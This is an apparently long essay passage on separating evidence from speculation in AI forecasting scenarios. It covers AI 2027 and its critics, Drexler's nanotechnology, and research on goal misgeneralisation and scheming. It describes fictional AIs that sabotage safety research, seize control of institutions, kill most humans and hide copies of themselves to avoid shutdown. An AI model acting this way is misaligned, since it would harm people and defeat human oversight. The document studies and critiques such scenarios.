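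An author who doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is should say so near the beginning and explain why they chose it. They might write, "We have not estimated how likely this is. We chose it because it puts the most strain on the plan." Authors should take the same care with individual sentences. "When the machine escapes, who will be liable?" should become "If a machine could copy itself to outside computers, and did, who would be liable?" The longer question is clumsier, but readers can see what they would have to believe before liability matters.

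## Separating speculation from claims about present systems

The word "if" marks a claim as conditional but doesn't show what supports it. One paragraph of a scenario may contain a test result, an extrapolated trend, a guess about a machine nobody has built, and a made-up company. If the author presents all four with the same confidence, readers can't tell which ones they could check. The author can help by labeling each claim as observed now, extrapolated from a measured trend, dependent on an unbuilt design, or invented for the story.

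### What each label requires

A claim counts as observed if someone has measured or documented what it describes in an existing system. The author should name the system, the test, the people who ran it and the date, so that others can look up the test or repeat it. "AI can program" doesn't qualify, because nobody could tell from it which system to test or what would count as success. The date matters because a claim about the best available system may stop being true within a year.

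An extrapolated claim should come with the measurements behind it, the formula of the curve that extends them, a reason to expect the trend to continue, and at least one alternative curve. If two curves fit the past data equally well but give different predictions, the author has chosen between them by judgement, and readers should know that.

A claim that depends on an unbuilt design needs an argument from stated assumptions, because nobody can measure a machine that doesn't exist. One example is the argument that AIXI would seize its reward signal. Experiments on present systems may make an assumption more or less believable, but the author has to explain why the unbuilt machine would share whatever produced the result.

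An invented detail needs no evidence, but it has to fit the rest of the story. The author can check whether a detail counts as invented by changing it. If a theft could happen in June instead of February without affecting what readers should conclude, the month is invented. If the change would affect the conclusion, the detail needs a different label and the evidence that label requires.

One sentence often contains several claims. A conclusion that needs all of them is no better supported than the weakest.

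### How AI 2027 is built

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025) tells the story of a few years of AI development, much of it month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote it with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that can order a burrito. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up its own research. By early 2027 its systems have nearly automated programming, and China steals one of them. The systems then improve their successors so quickly that superintelligence arrives within about a year. Staff notice signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

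The story has two endings. In the ending its authors thought more likely, the race continues, the machines gradually take charge of companies and governments, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain pauses briefly, switches to a safer kind of system and keeps control, but has too little time to be sure the change worked.

The story has numbered footnotes, boxes that readers can open for explanations, a panel of figures that changes as they scroll, and five supplements. The supplements cover computing power, security, the goals the machines might have, when programming might be automated, and how fast progress might be after that.

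A box at the end of 2026 in the story comes close to marking the border between two of the labels. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that everything up to that point is much better grounded than what follows. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI starts to speed up AI research, and they thought the pace in 2027 could plausibly be five times slower or faster than in the story.

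Individual sentences are harder to sort, because AI 2027 uses the present tense for both real events and predictions. A passage set in late 2025 says that real deployments no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The Gemini incident happened, but the improvement was a prediction when AI 2027 was published in April 2025, and the model under discussion, Agent-1, is fictional. A reader who doesn't know about the Gemini incident could easily take it for fiction, or take the improvement for fact.

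### Trading likelihood for detail

In August 2026, on episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He said a vague statement is more likely to be true, but a specific one gives people something to dispute or build on, even when it is improbable. The authors tried to choose what they considered most likely for the main points, such as whether the machines would have harmful goals and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details that they knew were individually unlikely.

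In the story, for example, the machines come to value things like power and survival for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The authors chose it from a list of hypotheses in the supplement on goals because they wanted to force themselves to commit to one.

They also didn't always choose the most likely event for each month. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. In any single month, probably nothing very strange will happen, but over 36 months the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. A story made only of likely months would therefore be unrealistically calm. Lifland thought that AI 2027 probably still had too few surprises, though he knew that critics would attack any he added. Scenario writers therefore have good reason to invent unlikely events and to label them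 as invented.

When the team began writing in early 2024, the date in the title was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event had a 50% chance of happening. Lifland said that this median had moved later by the time they published, but that nearly everyone on the team still saw 2027 as the most likely single year or close to it.

The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a probability of 10%, 2027 20%, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total first passes 50%. Readers who see "2027" on a title page are unlikely to work this out. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

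The team didn't calculate the date either. According to Lifland, they finished most of the work on computing power early and put the figures straight into the story. The supplements on dates and speed came later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of some events, but mainly explained the team's reasoning.

### The assumed curve

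The supplement on dates, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), is also the part that drew the most detailed criticism. It estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", meaning a system that could run 30 agents for every human research engineer on 5% of the company's computing power, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Their simpler model starts from METR's time horizons, this time at an 80% success rate. In early 2025 the longest horizon was 15 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on METR's tasks, while Nikola Jurkovic thought about six weeks would be enough. They estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Each gave a 40–50% probability to steady doubling and about the same to a faster, "superexponential" curve in which each doubling takes 10%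 less time than the one before.

In June 2025 the blogger and computational physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what that second curve implies. If the first doubling takes *T* months, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10*T*. With *T* at 4.5 months, the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 45 months, whatever the starting time horizon.

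The next table shows how much the choice of curve changes the time needed to reach Lifland's ten-year horizon. The figures assume 2,000 working hours in a year and leave out the model's other adjustments.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

With the real starting point, the faster curve halves the wait. An absurdly low starting point adds only eight months under that curve, but more than 13 years under steady doubling. A Reddit user tried a starting point of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, which mixes several curves. According to titotal, the median moved to 2035, but the most common result was still mid-2026.

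The model's second source of acceleration was an increasing speed-up of AI research by AI itself, which was applied to every curve, including the one labelled "exponential". titotal found that removing this speed-up from Lifland's version of the more complicated model moved the median about four years later. When he ran the simpler model backwards, it implied that AI research was already about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the benefit from AI tools was 3–30%.

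To support the faster curve, Lifland and Jurkovic pointed out that METR's horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months over the longer period, though they noted that this came from few data points. They also suggested that a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill for a two-month one. Finally, they argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would imply slower progress, because if the older models waited longer before release, the true gaps between models were wider than the release dates suggest. Lifland and Jurkovic later accepted that their argument was mistaken.

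To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves closely to METR's 11 data points. One gave an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other gave a horizon of only a few months. He then drew six curves, none of which he endorsed, that someone could defend with a plausible story about which points to ignore. One put the arrival of a superhuman coder in mid-2026, METR's own steady trend put it between 2031 and 2035, and a curve that levelled off never reached it.

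### How the authors replied

The authors paid titotal $500 for finding errors and published a full reply in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They agreed that many curves fit the data and that they had underdeveloped their case for the faster one, but said that, on further thought, they should have given that curve a higher probability.

Their main argument was that a superintelligence would by definition beat humans at coding tasks of every length, so its time horizon would probably be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. They answered the nanosecond test by arguing that doubling speed depends on how capable the machines already are, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under that rule, a machine with a 15-nanosecond horizon would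 need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

This is a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve. Growth could stay close to exponential for years and bend upwards only near the end, which the authors accept is conceivable. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his answers implied for the formula, he also found that the formula was too aggressive at short horizons. More importantly for labelling, the argument starts from the abilities of a superintelligence, which nobody has built. Readers who saw a line running up from METR's measurements would have taken the forecast for an extrapolation, but the shape of the line depended partly on that argument.

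Running the model backwards had exposed a programming error. In the model, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and, on Lifland's estimate, by 8.5 once superhuman coders arrived. Halfway there, the code used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. The authors had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. Together, the changes prompted by titotal, another critic named Peter Johnson, and the authors' own checks moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. At the end of December the team replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had.

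Two other disputes were about presentation. The more complicated model began with RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a curve to past scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026. But the simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen instead of that result, and Lifland's ranged from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first wrote that the supplement had left this out, then corrected himself, but still thought most readers would assume that the simulation used the fitted curve. The authors clarified the text and dropped the step from their next model.

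A graph on the AI 2027 website showed METR's data and a curve rising to match the scenario. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, although the model used 10%, and titotal learned from Lifland that the model hadn't produced the curve. Alexander had shared a version of it as AI 2027's prediction, and Kokotajlo had said that a new data point was consistent with it. The authors agreed that they should have used a real run of the model or said clearly that they hadn't. They added that the model's central path for 2025 was lower than the curve they drew, so the graph had understated how strongly the new results supported short timelines. They may be right, but readers had no way of knowing that the model's path was lower.

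The two sides also disagree about whether anyone should act on such a model. titotal wants strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone does, and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. The authors reply that people can't avoid the question, since someone deciding whether to spend years at law school either estimates how soon AI might change the profession or implicitly assumes that it won't be soon. Outside readers were also divided. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds titotal's demand for a close match with past data excessive in places. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models, although its author set the probability of the faster curve to about zero when trying the code.

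Lifland and Jurkovic have the better case for publishing an estimate, but titotal is more persuasive about how they presented it. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. By then the story had been public for eight months, and almost a million people had visited the website in its first few weeks.

### AI 2040 and the missing label

The AI Futures Project released its next large scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments take decisive action, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported it that day as a call to slow the race to superintelligence.

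The authors say the story is "what we think should happen, not what will happen". Kokotajlo repeated the point later that month in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise, and Alexander calls the story a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). But the authors also say the plan is plausible enough to aim for, so they had to include some realistic elements, desirable or not.

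Critics answer that readers can't tell which things those are. One critic calls the result an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a set of recommendations. This critic was a paid consultant on the drafts, and the project invited them to publish any remaining objections. In the story, people hand control of the world to AI in 2040, only two years after the science of making AI safe has matured. It is unclear whether the authors think this is the best outcome, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to persuade people to accept. The same doubt applies to the pace of change after the slowdown, which a character describes as five centuries of progress in five years. The critic doubts that anyone wants that, and advised the authors to remove every date after the international agreement.

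One reader responded that the appendices discuss how plausible and desirable various policies are, and that a supplement covers the handover. This material helps people who read it, but anyone who knows only the title will probably conclude that the authors recommend handing over control by 2040.

The four labels don't solve this, because they show how an author knows something, not whether the author wants it. A recommendation scenario needs a second label on each important event: wanted, accepted for the sake of something else, or included because it seemed realistic. The handover might be labeled "dependent on an unbuilt design; accepted", so a reader who would prefer a slower handover would know whether the authors agree.

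A recommendation can still contain forecasts. The claim that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action needs the same evidence as any other predicted date. According to a footnote quoted by a commenter on the announcement, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s in the scenario's economic model. That is roughly 70% a year for ten years, and it depends on machines that don't exist yet. Another commenter says the scenario relies on unstated political assumptions, such as American leaders accepting by 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that it can't be separated from relations with China. The same commenter asks why the government in the scenario doesn't simply take over the AI companies.

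Labels also have to make sense to the intended audience. In *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a reader says they have always struggled to see who such scenarios are for, since politicians neither know nor care about ideas such as acausal trade, a theory of how agents might cooperate without communicating. A policymaker can use the label "nobody has built this" without understanding the theory behind it.

### Labelling a paragraph

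Here is an invented paragraph of the usual kind:

> AI agents already handle fifteen-minute programming jobs reliably. By the end of 2028 they will handle jobs that take a month, and a leading laboratory will put them in charge of its research. The agents discover a way of learning that needs no large data centre, and within weeks they have built Heron, a machine far more intelligent than its makers. Heron hides a copy of itself on a hospital's computers in Rotterdam, where nobody finds it until spring.

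It contains at least seven claims.

| Claim | Label | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents handle fifteen-minute jobs reliably | Observed now | The system, test, date and success rate |
| They will handle month-long jobs by the end of 2028 | Extrapolated from a measured trend | The doubling time, and the result with a different one |
| A laboratory puts them in charge | Invented for the story | A believable motive |
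| They find a way of learning that needs no large data centre | Dependent on an unbuilt design | A reason to think such a method exists |
| They build a far more intelligent machine within weeks | Dependent on an unbuilt design | An account of what they do in those weeks, including any experiments |
| The machine can run on a hospital's computers and wants to hide | Dependent on an unbuilt design | Assumptions about its hardware and goals |
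| The name, the city and the season | Invented for the story | Nothing |

The first claim is too strong. METR measured an 80% success rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on test tasks, and few employers would describe a programmer as reliable if they failed one job in five. Newer models do much better, so the sentence also needs a date.

The second claim can be checked with arithmetic. A working month of 160 hours is 640 times as long as 15 minutes, so the horizon would have to double about 9.3 times. With the doubling time of 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, this would take 42 months from March 2025, until September 2028. METR's long-run doubling time for the 80% horizon was 7.5 months, which gives early 2031. The paragraph's date is right only if the faster pace continues.

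A rewritten version separates the claims that readers can check:

> In early 2025, METR found that the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 80% of the time on test tasks that take people 15 minutes. If that task length doubles every 4.5 months, it will reach a working month in September 2028, or in early 2031 if it doubles every 7.5 months. The rest is a story about a machine nobody knows how to build. We assume that AI systems find a way of learning that needs no large data centre, and that a machine built this way quickly becomes more intelligent than its makers, can run on ordinary computers and tries to avoid being switched off. In the story, a laboratory puts AI agents in charge of its research. They build a machine called Heron, which hides a copy of itself in a hospital.

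An editor could now delete the second paragraph without affecting the first. If METR found a mistake in its measurements, the author would need to correct only the first paragraph. The new version is longer and less exciting, and a whole scenario in this style would be hard to read. In a long story, the author could instead keep the narrative intact and put the checkable claims in a box at the start of each chapter.

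### Signs that the labels have failed

An editor can look for these problems in a draft:

- The author cites a present benchmark result as support for an unbuilt design. A high score on a programming test is evidence about the system that took the test. It doesn't show that a different kind of machine would deceive its makers, or that it would be safe. The reverse mistake is to cite a low score as proof that no future machine could do the task.
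- A footnote supports a neighbouring claim and not the one it follows. Davies, in *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, accuses the authors of repeatedly citing reports that contain no evidence for their predictions. Readers can test an accusation like this by opening the footnotes one at a time.
- The author describes a curve only as "exponential" or "accelerating". Without the formula, readers can't discover that it reaches infinity on a fixed date.
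- A graph shows real measurements and a projected line in the same style, or the line didn't come from the model that the text describes.
- Somebody's estimate looks like a measurement. Lifland and Jurkovic avoid this in one table by printing several people's estimates side by side. Lifland thought that AI would need six more months to learn to work without constant feedback, Jurkovic thought three, and outside forecasters thought 18.
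- The only warning about uncertainty is in a supplement, or the author added it after most people had read the story.
- The text refers to "today's systems" without a date or a name.
- Exact details make a guess look researched. An author who knows the month of a theft but not how the stolen system works has invented the month.

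## Turning speculation into technology and research

People may act on a claim that nobody can check yet, even when its author tells readers so by labeling it "dependent on an unbuilt design". Politicians have paid for research partly because of machines that existed only in books, and entrepreneurs have founded companies after reading warnings about superintelligence. Researchers have also turned a few speculative claims into experiments on existing systems.

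### Molecular machines and the nanotechnology budget

In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things by positioning reactive molecules one after another. He thought they could make almost anything cheaply, but also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control. In 1992 he explained his ideas to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large federal research programme.

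Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He first calculated that one assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make thirty grams of material, which might contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. Assemblers would therefore have to build more assemblers. If each made a copy every second, there would be more than a billion billion after a minute, and together they could make the thirty grams in under a thousandth of a second.

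Smalley then argued that nobody could build even one assembler. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold several atoms at once in a space about a nanometre across, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms they held would bond to them. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes Smalley as writing that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers".

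In an open letter that appears in Drexler and Smalley's *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Drexler answered that his assemblers neither had nor needed such fingers. Enzymes already bring reactive molecules together without them, and so do ribosomes, which build proteins in cells. According to the Foresight Institute, Smalley conceded in December 2003 that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But he objected that living things, whose enzymes work in water, can't make steel or silicon crystals.

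Neither man settled the question. Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build some things, but Drexler was claiming much more. The New Atlantis (2004) argued that no critic had sustained a scientific case against his design in the dozen years since he set it out rigorously. But nobody had tried to build the machine, so the lack of a sustained critique is weak evidence that it would work.

People also disagreed about what Congress thought it was funding. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers had Drexler's vision in mind, not the "stain-free nano-pants" of mainstream industry. Mark Modzelewski, who spoke for the industry, said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress was interested in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes him explaining why the 2003 nanotechnology bill ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly",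 in which molecules arrange themselves, instead of molecular manufacturing. Both accounts could be partly right if the vision attracted politicians but scientists then kept it out of the details. Neither offers a survey of lawmakers, so it is hard to say how much of the funding was due to Drexler's vision.

The field has since produced better coatings and composites, quantum dots for television screens, and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. Biologists learned to design new proteins, which Drexler had proposed in 1981 as a first step towards molecular machinery, though they mostly wanted them for medicine and research. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler's vision probably helped nanotechnology win attention, but the scientists who received the money spent it on things they already knew how to start making. By 2007, when Nordmann complained about speculative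 nanoethics, the field had little in common with the vision.

### Warnings that helped to start companies

Speculation about superintelligence had a more direct effect, because some of its readers set out to build the machine.

Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, partly about AIXI. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute had helped start. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers.

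The influence on OpenAI is easier to document. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a best-seller. Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups, wrote in his early 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* that the book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also repeated a version of instrumental convergence, writing that a machine might wipe people out without hating them, just as people wash their hands without ill will towards bacteria. That May he emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and others announced OpenAI in December.

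Their stated remedy was to spread the technology. In an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a few. In the same interview, quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, Altman said that everyone should have free access to AI, and that he did not want one entity vastly more powerful than any person. *Should AI Be Open?* questioned this plan. Sharing AI helps if the main danger is that one owner will have too much power, but if the machine itself is dangerous, sharing gives more people the chance to build it badly. Readers of the same book could therefore agree that superintelligence was dangerous but draw opposite conclusions about what to do.

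In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about superintelligent machines, had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and with playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. This is one founder's opinion, and it doesn't show how much later the technology would have arrived without Yudkowsky. Neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012 for reasons unrelated to these warnings, and large companies would have pursued them anyway. But the warnings influenced who founded two leading laboratories and what those founders said they were trying to build, so they may well have sped up the development of such machines.

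### From a thought experiment to CoinRun

Researchers have used speculation more cautiously, as a source of hypotheses. One of the most productive came from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They observed that training is a search, in which software looks for parameters that score well on an objective chosen by the designers. They asked what would happen if this search found a network that also searched, by considering possible plans and choosing those that scored well on an objective stored inside the network. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser.

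A trained network's objective might differ from its designers'. Suppose people train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them. If they then put the agent in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, it may navigate expertly to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues used "inner alignment" for the problem of matching the network's objective to the training objective, and "outer alignment" for the problem of choosing a training objective that captures what people want.

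"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser by its inner workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. A trained network might likewise behave as though it had a goal while only applying learned rules of thumb. In a footnote, the paper acknowledges assuming that internal search would give a system a coherent objective, and says that this needs further work.

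The door example suggested an experiment, and a suitable video game already existed. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) had introduced CoinRun, a game for testing whether trained agents could cope with levels they hadn't seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. It receives a reward only for collecting the coin.

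In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation because the agents' abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal did not.

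An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so as one of several checks, the researchers calculated how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, which might mean they had learned to seek it to some degree. *CoinRun* (2023) suggests another explanation for a small advantage in its own version of the experiment, which is that the agent may simply have learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

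The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 trials. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of the system had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so it is misleading to say that the system acquired a single goal.

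They also proposed a way to distinguish a wrong goal from mere incompetence, by comparing how probable a path would be if the system were pursuing a goal with how probable it would be if the system were following fixed reactions. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The path to the goal's old location was about eight million times as probable if the system was pursuing a goal (the negative natural logarithms of the two probabilities were 14.1 and 30). They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical for large and complex environments.

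The experiments confirmed only part of the original hypothesis. They showed that correct rewards can produce an agent that competently does the wrong thing, but Langosco and colleagues say they did not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. A habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would explain the results without any internal search.

The same experiments suggested a remedy, since agents went for the coin much more reliably when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for agents to learn to find coins anywhere.

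*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a few varied levels may not always be enough. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in 1% of levels, and an agent always runs to the end. Its average reward is 0.99 out of 1, so training that maximizes average reward does little to correct it. Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. In the unusual levels the agent's regret is 1, so training that minimizes the worst regret concentrates on those levels. In grid worlds, methods of this kind were more robust than the standard one, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. They also need some levels in which the two goals require different behaviour, and designers can provide those only if they can think of the difference or their software can find it.

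### Finding a planner inside a network

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested the half of the hypothesis that CoinRun had left open, whether training can produce internal search. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they reverse-engineered a network that had learned to play Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless move may make a level unsolvable. The network's designers had trained it only with rewards and had not programmed it to plan.

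The network stores its intended moves as activity in particular groups of artificial neurons. It extends possible paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can replace it. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the memory of the 59 groups they had identified with paths, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 groups reduced it by 10.5%. By changing the activity directly, they could usually make the agent take a different move of their choosing.

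The Sokoban result is good evidence that training can produce something like planning without anyone asking for it. It does not show a network planning towards a goal its designers didn't want, because the network was solving the puzzle it was rewarded for solving. The CoinRun network did learn the wrong goal, but there is no proof that it planned. Both networks are also tiny compared with a language model.

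### Do more capable models err coherently?

A machine that secretly pursues one goal for years, as in many stories about superintelligence, has to be consistent as well as clever. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this on existing models. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into bias, which is the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, which is inconsistency between attempts:

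error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues defined error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. A score of 0 means every mistake is consistent, and a score of 1 means the mistakes follow no pattern. If advanced machines fail by pursuing the wrong goal, their errors should be mostly bias. If their errors are mostly variance, the researchers expect failures more like industrial accidents.

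The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. To check whether this was only because harder questions take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

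Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point before they learned to move towards it reliably.

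The measure itself can mislead. In the programming tasks, a model scores 1 for each test its code passes and 0 for each test it fails. If it passes a certain test with probability *p*, then

error = 1 − *p*, bias² = (1 − *p*)², variance = *p*(1 − *p*),

and variance divided by error is simply *p*. A model that always fails the test gets an error-incoherence of 0. One that passes nine times out of ten gets 0.9, even though most people would call it fairly consistent. An improving model can therefore appear to become less coherent. This doesn't explain the result about long and short attempts, because those had similar scores, but it is a reason to be careful when comparing models of different ability.

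In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) raise broader objections. They say most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend with model size when applied to the same raw data. They also point out that a coherent agent may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference. So they wrote 175 short, clear questions, most about serious matters, and asked a model each one 20 times. Another model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at the same time.

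Entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, measures the spread of answers, where *p* is the share of answers that take each position. Twenty answers that take the same position give 0, and an even split between two positions gives 0.69. Raising *e* to the entropy gives the effective number of positions, which for the even split is e^0.69, or about 2. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06, or about 1.06 effective positions per question. Models that researchers had trained on narrow bad habits were much less consistent. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible answers when asked who it was.

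That last result matters to researchers who use such models as stand-ins for a scheming superintelligence, because they may report how often a model gives a malicious answer without checking whether the answers belong to one consistent character. However, two of the worst performers had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage from training may explain part of their incoherence.

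Graham and colleagues don't claim to have proved that leading models are coherent. They asked short questions, while the strongest evidence from Hägele and colleagues comes from long tasks, so both groups could be right about what they measured. There is fairly good evidence that long chains of reasoning produce less consistent errors, but only weak evidence that greater ability makes models less coherent. The models in *The Hot Mess of AI* also date from 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

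The two groups also did not measure how well a model would pursue a hidden goal. Hägele and colleagues needed tasks with known answers to calculate bias, and they believe the objectives in those tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that if designers train a system on a badly chosen objective, it may learn that objective better and show less variance as it improves, and so competently do the wrong thing. An author who describes a machine that makes no mistakes for several years should list that consistency among the story's assumptions.

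### Research on idealised agents

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, supported the work of Hubinger and colleagues, but its main agenda, published in 2014, was about idealised agents. Its researchers thought nobody could make a superintelligence safe without first understanding what good reasoning and decision-making would be for such a machine. They asked, for example, how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to prove, how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how to design an agent that wouldn't resist correction.

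In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. For instance, before working out a distant digit of π, it could learn to give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. But the procedure is far too slow to use, and nobody has turned it into a method for making a trained machine safe.

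MIRI began new lines of research in 2017, mostly in private. In December 2020 it announced that these had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main effort. In January 2024 it said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It explained that alignment work was going too slowly to succeed in time, while AI was advancing quickly and governments and the public had become more willing to listen.

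MIRI's main complaint was about time. It did not say that its theorems were wrong or that the questions had been pointless. The agenda also lacked the quick experimental tests that helped the work on learned goals. A researcher with a red-door hypothesis could move a coin and see within days whether the hypothesis was wrong. Researchers studying an ideal agent could not test their assumptions on any existing machine, so they had to judge progress by whether the theory seemed to be getting clearer. Their work might still be valuable if a future machine turns out to be nothing like a language model, whereas the CoinRun and language-model experiments depend on the prosaic assumption, or at least on some resemblance between present and future training.

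### Chimpanzees and scheming

Researchers who have an existing system to test can still see what they expect to see. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, criticises research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

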